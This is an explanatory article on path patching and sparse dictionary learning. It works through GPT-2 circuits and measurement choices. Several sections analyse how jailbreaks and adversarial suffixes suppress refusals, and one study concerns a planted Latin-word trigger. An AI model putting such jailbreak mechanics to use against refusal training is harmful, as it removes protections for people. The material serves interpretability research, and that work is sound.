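# Path patching and sparse dictionary learning: finding the internal causes of neural network failures

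## What it means to locate a failure inside a network

Path patching and sparse dictionary learning are methods from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers use them, among other things, to explain failures, such as when an image classifier mislabels a slightly altered photograph or a chat model answers a request that it normally refuses. Path patching shows where the cause of a behaviour lies by swapping internal signals along chosen routes through the network and measuring how the output changes. Sparse dictionary learning suggests what the signals in a layer mean by rewriting the layer's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, many of which a person can name.

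External tests can show that a model fails and on which inputs. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, such tests cannot distinguish between two models that produce the same answers through different internal processes. One may rely on a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and following one sentence through a small transformer introduces most of the terms needed here. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, predicts the word "Mary" after a prompt that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to".

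A tokenizer first splits the text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that all 12 layers of GPT-2 small read from and add to. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input.

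Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads, 12 per layer in this model, move information from earlier token positions to a later one. A head computes a query vector at the later position and a key vector at every position up to that point; the better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then mixes a third set of vectors, the values, in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the mix to the residual stream at the later position. The other part is the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector separately and adds its result to the stream as well. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors, Barez and colleagues write the whole computation as a running total:

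residual stream after layer L = starting vectors + attention outputs of layers 1 to L + MLP outputs of layers 1 to L

Each component's contribution is a separate term in this total, so a researcher can replace one term with another, which patching requires. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that yields one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

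For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found three main groups of heads. Heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and pass on the fact that the name has occurred before. A later group carries this information to the final position, where it turns the attention of still later heads, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it towards the output. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. The full account includes 26 heads. Researchers use the term circuit for a small set of components and connections that they claim produces a behaviour. This circuit is incomplete because it leaves the MLP layers almost unexamined, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are disabled.

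### Adversarial examples, refusals and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph of a cat "toaster" after someone changes a few thousand pixels by amounts no viewer would notice.

Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline certain requests, usually by showing it many such requests together with the refusals its developers want. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Suppose a publisher trains a reading assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The assistant declines when a reader asks who the murderer is, but if the reader presents the same question as a proofreading job and the assistant answers, the reader has jailbroken it. Real cases involve requests for harmful help,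 but there too the model already had the answer and failed to refuse.

For failures of this sort, we can compare the input that causes the failure with a similar one that the network handles correctly, such as the original of an altered photograph or the plain version of a jailbreak request, which the model refuses. Something inside the network differs between the two runs, and that difference must reach the output by some path.

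### Where the failure arises and what the signal means

An explanation of such a failure has to cover where in the network it arises and what the responsible signal represents. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define localisation as finding the parts of a network that matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. Patching methods might identify two heads in layer 13, acting at the final token, without showing what the heads pass along. A dictionary might show that a pattern someone has labelled "request for fiction" is strongly active in layer 13 during a jailbreak, but this alone does not establish that the output depends on the pattern.

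*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traces a harmless failure in GPT-2 Medium to specific attention heads. The model was given short lists of coloured objects (a blue pencil, a black necklace, a yellow lighter) and asked for the colour of one of them. It always answered with one of the three listed colours but picked the right one only 49.6 percent of the time, so the fault evidently lay in choosing among the options rather than finding them. Path patching showed that this task shares about 78 percent of its most important heads with the task about Mary and John. The heads that suppress the wrong name in that task were also active in this one, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike.

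They then forced three of these suppressing heads and one other head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent with no new mistakes. The researchers had to supply the wrong colours, so this method can't fix mistakes on questions whose answers are unknown. Part of the gain is close to automatic, since the fourth head lowers the logit of any word it attends to, and adjusting it alone brought accuracy to 78.1 percent. The three suppressing heads are better evidence. Adjusting only them brought accuracy to 81.5 percent, and the name-moving heads later in the network attended less to the wrong colours, as the researchers had predicted from the earlier circuit.

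### Why a correlation is not enough

Activations that differ between a failing run and a normal run did not necessarily cause the failure. Changing the input changes many activations, and many of those have no effect on the output. Linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations, have the same problem. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may contain a piece of information by coincidence, without the model ever using it.

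Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90 percent accuracy from a single patch containing an object, but replacing the activations of such patches did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly. Yet when the researchers transplanted one object's activations at that depth from a two-object image into the same object's place in a one-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2.

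Language models behave similarly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. They split the activations into dictionary features, each a learned direction in activation space together with its strength on a given input. They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both counts flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe weight flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

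A probe can also miss a real cause. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined a model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger, three Latin words that switch its output from English to French. Through much of the middle and later layers, probes for language classified the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the final token position at any of those layers stopped the switch. This intervention is blunt, since it also damages the model's other abilities, but it shows that the signal passed through that position at layers where the probes did not detect it.

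### Activation patching in three runs

Researchers can test whether an internal signal affects a network's output by changing that signal while keeping the input fixed. In activation patching, the replacement signal comes from a run of the same model on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two prompts about landmarks.

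1. In the source run, the model processes "The Louvre is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the base run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher notes the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored value from the Louvre prompt. Everything downstream then runs as usual on the altered signal.

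If "Paris" gains on "Rome", the component carries something that depends on the landmark and that the output depends on in turn. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. A common score expresses the shift as a share of the whole distance between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

As an invented example, suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is −5 in the base run, +5 in the source run and +1 in the patched run. The recovery is then 6/10, or 60 percent. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, computes the same fraction for every layer and token position, using prompts that differ in the word, the letter or both.

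Kulumba and colleagues used patching on the Latin trigger, with the trigger present in the source run and replaced by noise in the base run. The final MLP layer recovered about 62 percent of the preference for French, while no single head in the early layers, where the model assembles the trigger, recovered more than about 3 percent. Many MLP layers in between scored from −5 to −20 percent. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative scores to the mismatch between one patched component and its unpatched surroundings rather than to active resistance to French, so recovery scores need some interpretation.

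For a jailbreak, the base run could be the run where the model answers, and the source run the one where it refuses. If copying one head's activation from the source run into the base run restores the refusal, the failure depends on that head's activation. However, activation patching doesn't show which route the effect takes, because the new value spreads to everything downstream. A head that acts on the output directly can get the same score as one that acts only through another head. Path patching separates these cases by replacing the signal only along chosen routes and keeping the base values on all others.

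### Why single neurons are poor units

Researchers need to patch or name sensible units, and neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP layer, mostly are not. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report the same of attention heads in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature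 was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature looks like its neighbour at about 31 percent strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). This interference does little damage as long as two features are seldom active together. But each neuron then mixes several features, and patching it swaps a bit of each. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can arise even in networks with enough dimensions to represent every feature separately.

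### Where the methods come from

Patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In a 2001 example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug acts on a disease directly, but it also causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied the method to language models, measuring the effects that pass through neurons and attention heads. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent. To find a neuron's share in this change, the researchers kept the word "nurse" and set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man". Much of the effect ran through relatively few components.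 Networks suit this kind of analysis better than patients do, because the same network can be run on both versions of the sentence.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to distinguish direct effects between attention heads from indirect ones. A year later, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths through a network and showed that it measures a version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

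Sparse dictionary learning has an older and separate origin in neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual system describes each image with a few active elements from a large set. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the activations of a language model in 2021. In 2023, two groups, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and one at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few dictionary features. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the technique worked on models with billions of parameters and yielded millions of features. Researchers had also combined it with patching by then. Heimersheim and Nanda list sparse autoencoder features among the components a researcher can patch, along with attention heads, MLP outputs and neurons.

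## Choosing the prompts, the measure and the replacement values

Before patching, a researcher must choose two prompts, which run to alter, the values to insert and a measure of the change in the output. Each choice affects which components appear to matter.

### Pairs of prompts

Patching can only find components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a source prompt about the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces how it handles the language. Patching misses components that behave the same on both prompts, even if the model needs them. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss the components that determine that the answer should be a country.

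The prompts should therefore differ only in the property under study. Their tokens should also line up, because patching usually copies an activation into the same position of the other run. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, followed both rules when they studied code with cues (comments or names) that contradict what it does. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python snippets: one in which everything agrees, one with a changed cue (such as "odd" in place of "even") and one with changed code (such as 1 in place of 0). Each change kept the number of tokens the same in all four models they tested. When cue and code disagreed, the models' accuracy at predicting the snippet's output was 39.7 percentage points lower on average. Because so little differed within a pair, patching could trace the conflict to specific places. The largest effects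 were at the changed word around layer 2, at a few intermediate tokens around layers 10 and 11, and at the last token around layers 23 to 26.

Prompts with the same number of tokens can still be misaligned. Suppose two five-word prompts each have six tokens, but the tokenizer splits the second word in the first prompt and the fourth word in the second. Patching the fourth token from the first prompt into the second would copy the activation of the third word onto the first half of the fourth word. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) rules this out by accepting only pairs whose word boundaries all fall at the same token positions.

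A refused request and its jailbroken version usually break both rules. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) point out in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that a jailbreak can have any format and length as long as it works. It might put a one-sentence question inside a page of fiction, so most of its tokens have no counterpart in the plain request. The two prompts then differ in style, subject and length as well as in whether the model refuses, and any of these differences could cause the effect of a patch.

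One way to compare prompts of different lengths is to patch only the template tokens, the fixed chat-format tokens between the user's request and the model's reply, because these are the same in every prompt. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) did this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* to study adversarial suffixes, which are machine-optimised strings that an attacker adds to a request. They paired 300 successful attacks with failed ones that contained the same request but a different suffix. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens, in all layers, from the successful attacks into the failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Since the request was the same, the difference must have come from the suffix, but this design leaves out any effect that bypasses the template tokens.

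Researchers can also align prompts of unequal length. Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip tokens of the plain request until it is as long as the jailbreak, a matching they call arbitrary. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts with fixed section markers, matches the markers and interpolates the positions between them. This method suits prompts with fixed sections, but few jailbreaks share such a structure with the plain request.

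### Which run to alter

Copying activations from the refusing run into the jailbroken run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether the overwritten values were necessary for the refusal. If the refusal disappears, it depended on those values.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising copies from a run that shows the behaviour under study into one that does not, and noising does the reverse. The labels swap if the behaviour under study is the jailbreak itself. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied from successful attacks into failed ones, so their experiment was denoising and tested what is sufficient for the jailbreak.

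The two directions can disagree. Suppose, as an invented example, that two heads respond to harmful requests and that a jailbreak silences both. The result of patching one of them depends on how the rest of the network combines their signals:

| Patch to one head | Refusal needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| From the refusing run into the jailbroken run | No effect | Refusal returns |
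| From the jailbroken run into the refusing run | Refusal disappears | No effect |

A researcher who patches single heads in only one direction could conclude that neither head matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly proves, for an idealised model, that patching any one of several redundant components can flip a decision even when removing any one of them changes nothing.

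Real models have such redundancy. When researchers disable a name mover head in GPT-2 small, backup heads partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution, so the original component's effect was still visible but appeared at only about 30 percent of its true size.

Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize", because that activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head's output alone fails because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words.

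*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a set of components "the" mechanism just because patching it changes the output, since other components might be equally sufficient. It recommends testing both directions as a partial remedy. Abdelsalam and colleagues did this with their code snippets and found the same sequence of layers in both directions.

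### Replacement values

The inserted activation doesn't have to come from a matched prompt. Researchers commonly use one of four replacements:

| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component contributes | The component may never output zero in normal use |
| Mean over many inputs | Whatever varies from input to input | The average may not resemble any real case |
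| Value from a run with Gaussian (random) noise added to some input vectors | The information in those tokens | The noisy vectors match no real token |
| Value from another real input | Only what differs between the two inputs | The result depends on the input chosen |

The first two are forms of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and repeats its main experiments with means. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searches for neurons behind refusal in models that read both images and text. It avoids zeros because they can disturb a model in ways unrelated to safety, and instead replaces each neuron's activation with its average over harmless queries. It also patches 300 control neurons in the same way to measure how much neurons outside its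 list of candidates matter.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared noise with real replacements in GPT-2 small. They gave the model prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model usually continues with a number somewhat larger than N. To find the attention heads that use N, they replaced the output of one head at a time, either with its value when noise corrupted the input or with its value for a different number. Two heads, 5.6 and 6.1 (layer 5, head 6 and layer 6, head 1, counting from zero), reacted differently to the two replacements. The table gives the probability that the model continues with a number at all:

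| Heads replaced | Noisy input | Another number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Using a different number made almost no difference, which suggests that these heads don't carry the value of N. Noise, however, lowered the chance of a numerical completion. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that the heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. The noise may also have disrupted later heads by feeding them signals unlike any they normally receive. The real replacements narrowed the search by excluding heads that only register the presence of a number, because every source prompt contained one.

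Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found evidence that noise disrupts a model's normal workings. They had GPT-2 small complete a sentence about Mary and John, and corrupted the second "John" either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary". On unaltered prompts, the name mover heads gave 58 percent of their attention to the correct name. When "Mary" replaced "John", the heads kept this pattern with the two names' roles switched. With noise, they gave 26 percent of their attention to one name and 21 percent to the other.

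Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference when they had replaced the name, but only 49 percent of it when they had added noise. They recommend using real replacement tokens wherever possible, and noise only when no suitable token exists or the tokens can't be aligned.

### Measuring the change

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change this difference, so the measure is useful for studying how the model chooses between names. Suppose the correct answer, "Mary", has a logit of 10 in the base run and the wrong answer, "John", has 15, a difference of −5. If a patch raises "Mary" to 13, the difference becomes −2. A patch that leaves "Mary" at 10 and lowers "John" to 12 also gives −2, but it may only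 have damaged the model's ability to produce the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda, who trust the logit difference most, therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

Patches that add equal amounts to the logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible tokens, a logit difference of −5 would give "Mary" a probability of 0.7 percent. Three successive patches that each add 3 to the difference would raise that probability to 11.9, 73.1 and 98.2 percent. The second patch appears more than five times as important as the first, only because it starts from a higher logit difference. Measures based only on whether the answer is right are coarser still, and here they would attribute the whole change to the second patch.

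Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had a probability of only 3 percent, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below their detection threshold. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

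KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the patch. If p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) the patched one, it is the sum over all tokens of

p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and rises with any change, helpful or harmful. In the number experiment, replacing all heads' values with those for another number left the probability of a numerical completion at 88.1 percent, but the KL divergence was 3.1, larger than under noise. The model still produced numbers, but different ones. A drawback of KL divergence is that it also rises with changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

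Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so it doesn't measure how the model distributes probability among the other tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that average loss can mislead, because it may barely change when a patch raises the loss on some prompts and lowers it on others. They recommend averaging the size of each change, unless the cancellation is deliberate. For example, a dataset can include equal numbers of questions about which of two animals is bigger and which is smaller, so that a preference for common animal names cancels out.

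When an answer takes several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values off bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens rather than scoring only the first digits. Recovery scores become unstable when the two unpatched runs hardly differ, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Abdelsalam and colleagues checked that their results held when they excluded pairs whose unpatched runs differed by less than 0.10 logits.

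### The first token as a stand-in for refusal

Refusal has no single correct token to score. The most direct test is to let the patched model write its whole reply and have a person or another model judge it. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier that grades the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1, and counted 0.65 or more as a successful attack and 0.35 or less as a failed one. This takes a lot of computation during a search. Patching 1,000 heads on 100 prompts takes 100,000 runs, and each run takes 512 steps of computation for a 512-token reply, compared with one step for a first-token score.

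Many researchers therefore score only the first token of the reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the tokens with which a model typically begins a refusal. For Llama 3 this is "I", as in "I cannot", and for Qwen "I" and "As", as in "As an AI". If P is the total, the score is

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

The score is 0 when P is 50 percent and about 2.2 when P is 90 percent.

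The shortcut works well on ordinary requests to some models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked it against full replies from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and found that these tokens begin the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. The shortcut works less well on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores the probability of the opening "I can't", which begins about 88 percent of that model's refusals, but the score ranked a random refusal above a random non-refusal only about 76 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

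Jailbreaks make the shortcut even less reliable, because some change how a reply begins without changing what follows, or the reverse. Kumar and Ahuja compared the refusal of a plain request with the harmful answer to its jailbroken version. The two began with the same word in 10.0 percent of pairs for Llama and 5.5 percent for Gemma 2, mostly with a few types of jailbreak. In one case the model began with a standard refusal and then answered anyway. In another, the opening "I" was a Roman numeral. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the opposite error in failed attacks in which the model began with "Sure" and then refused.

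Some researchers also subtract a score for compliant openings such as "Sure" and "Here". *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that it still measures wording rather than the safety of the finished answer. Searching the full reply for refusal phrases is not reliable either. The 2024 study of refusal describes a model that was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that there is none, a reply that contained no refusal phrase and nothing harmful. Automatic judges also make mistakes, and Kumar and Ahuja noticed that theirs tended to label some harmful replies harmless.

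A sensible compromise is to measure the first token during the search and confirm the main findings on judged replies. Kumar and Ahuja did this for 50 Llama prompts, and the method that performed best on the first token also performed best on the judged replies.

### How far results depend on these choices

Zhang and Nanda repeated several published analyses with different corruptions and measures. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, earlier work using noise had located the key computation in the early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost vanished with real replacements. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with real replacements. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, real replacements located the computation more sharply.

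The results also depended on the measure. With real replacements, the effects at the last token of the subject added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. The choice of which tokens to corrupt mattered too. In the task about Mary and John, corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers under either measure, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

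When two sets of prompts produce different circuits, the model may still be doing the same computation on both. Researchers can check this by testing each circuit on the other's prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the input tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and visibly different from those for common tokens. But circuits found on one group of tokens generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency gave different circuits.

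A circuit also looks better when researchers test it less strictly. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

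## Path patching step by step

Path patching separates the paths that activation patching mixes together. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching just the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

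### Splitting a small network into paths

A computational graph represents a calculation as nodes, which are functions, and arrows, which carry values from one function to the next. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain path patching with a graph of two functions and skip connections like those of a residual stream:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

f1's input is the sum of x and f0's output, and the final output is the sum of x, f0's output and f1's output. For example, let f0(x) = 2x and f1(z) = max(0, z − 5), so f1 outputs zero unless its input exceeds 5. With a base input of 2, f0 outputs 4, f1 receives 6 and outputs 1, and the total is 7. With a source input of 1, f0 outputs 2, f1 receives 3 and outputs 0, and the total is 3.

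Activation patching replaces f0's output of 4 with 2 in the base run. Then f1 receives 4 and outputs 0, and the total falls from 7 to 4. f0 affects the output both directly and through f1, so we can't tell from this drop of 3 how much came by each route.

To separate the routes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the graph with an operation they call Treeify. Wherever several functions read the same node, they copy that node, together with everything that feeds into it, until each reader has its own copy. Every path from input to output then starts from a separate copy of the input. The small network has four paths:

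G(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

If all four copies have the same value, the output is the same as before. But a researcher can now give the source input to some paths and the base input to the rest:

| Paths given the source input | Calculation | Output | Fall from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | f1(4 + 2) + 4 + 2 | 7 | 0 |
| f0 directly to the output | f1(4 + 2) + 2 + 2 | 5 | 2 |
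| f0 through f1 | f1(2 + 2) + 4 + 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Both of f0's paths | f1(2 + 2) + 2 + 2 | 4 | 3 |
| x directly into f1 | f1(4 + 1) + 4 + 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Both inputs to f1 | f1(2 + 1) + 4 + 2 | 6 | 1 |
| All four | f1(2 + 1) + 2 + 1 | 3 | 4 |

The effects of f0's two paths add up to 3, because the paths meet only in the final sum. The effects of the two paths into f1 aren't additive. Patching either path or both lowers the output by 1, because either change alone brings f1's input down to 5 or less, where f1 outputs zero.

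### Testing a set of paths

In this framework, a hypothesis is a set P of paths that supposedly matter for a behaviour. To test it, the researcher gives the base input to every path in P and the source input to all other paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. In most patching experiments, the researcher instead patches a component that might matter and looks for a change in the output.

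Write G(base) and G(source) for the outputs of the unpatched runs, G_P for the output when only the paths in P keep the base input, and δ for a measure of how much two outputs differ, such as the absolute difference or the KL divergence. Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives:

average unexplained effect (AUE) = average of δ(G(base), G_P)

average total effect (ATE) = average of δ(G(base), G(source))

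proportion explained = (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

For the single pair of inputs in the small network, the total effect is 4. The hypothesis that every path matters except the one from f0 through f1 leaves an effect of 1 unexplained, so it explains 75 percent of the total. The hypothesis that neither path into f1 matters also explains 75 percent, using one fewer path. The score can be negative if patching the supposedly unimportant paths changes the output more than replacing the whole input does.

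A hypothesis can score well on average and still have large errors on a few inputs. When rare failures matter, as they often do with adversarial examples and jailbreaks, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest unexplained effect instead. The score can also be misleading when δ measures the change in loss. If the model is usually right and very confident, replacing the whole input raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100 percent.

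All paths outside P receive the same source input. Suppose three components compute the same value and a later one averages their outputs. If all three receive the same source input, the average is a value the network would produce on that input. If they receive different ones, the average is a blend the network might never produce, which could make later components behave unusually. Using one source input also saves computation. A signal can pass through each layer or skip it, so every layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which makes 2^24, or almost 17 million, paths before splitting the layers into heads and tokens. With a single source input, software can calculate the shared parts of these paths once and reuse them.

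### Pearl's path-specific effects

The same idea appears in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the online version of the 2001 paper with the aspirin example. Suppose X affects Y along the chain X → Z → W → Y, but X also affects W directly, and Z also affects Y directly. Z and W both have to change for the effect to pass along the full chain, so we can't isolate it by holding either constant. Pearl instead changes which values each variable responds to. W responds to the new value of Z but the old value of X, and Y responds to the new value of W but the old value of Z. Similarly, in the table's third row, f1 receives f0's source value while the final sum still receives f0's base value.

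Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that G_P is the quantity Pearl defined, but without the randomness of Pearl's models. The paths outside P carry Pearl's new value.

Pearl also showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems but not in general. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the discrepancy in activation patching. The residual stream carries information around every component, so when a researcher patches one component, the rest of the signal stays as it was. Later nonlinear functions then combine the two. If Y(a, b) is the output when the component has its value from run a and the rest of the network has its values from run b, the interaction is:

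interaction = Y(base, base) − Y(base, source) − Y(source, base) + Y(source, source)

For f0 in the small network, the interaction is 7 − 5 − 4 + 3 = 1. This is the difference between the effects of two patches: copying f0's source value into the base run lowers the output by 3, while copying its base value into the source run raises the output by only 2. Confining a patch to one path doesn't remove interactions, as the two paths into f1 show.

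Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the component, or the rest of the signal, differs only slightly between the two inputs. They ranked the heads of several models by the effect of patching in each direction. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996) in GPT-2 small on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium on the task about Mary and John, with a source prompt containing three unrelated names. The ranking of heads can therefore depend heavily on the direction of patching when the prompts differ a lot, as a jailbreak and a plain request do.

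### The sender-receiver procedure

Researchers don't need to copy the whole graph to test one connection. The original procedure of Wang and colleagues measures how a sender, which is one attention head, affects one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four runs:

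1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the base prompt again with the sender's output set to its source value and the outputs of all other heads frozen at their base values. Recompute the MLP layers and normalisation steps, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the base prompt once more, insert the recorded input at the receiver and let everything after it respond normally. Compare the output with that of the unpatched base run.

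With f0 as the sender and f1 as the receiver, step 3 records an input of 4 for f1, and step 4 gives an output of 6, as in the table.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 prevents the sender from influencing the receiver through them. In step 4 nothing is frozen, so the receiver's altered signal can spread by every route. The procedure therefore isolates the sender's direct effect on the receiver, but not the route from the receiver to the output. An effect that passes through the MLP layers still counts as "direct", because those layers respond to the patch in step 3.

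### The circuit behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues used this procedure to find the circuit that makes GPT-2 small complete the sentence about Mary and John. Each source prompt had the same structure as its base prompt but contained three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly and then for heads that affect those heads.

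| Receiver | Heads found | Their role |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Final residual stream | Negative name movers: 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Queries of the name movers | S-inhibition heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
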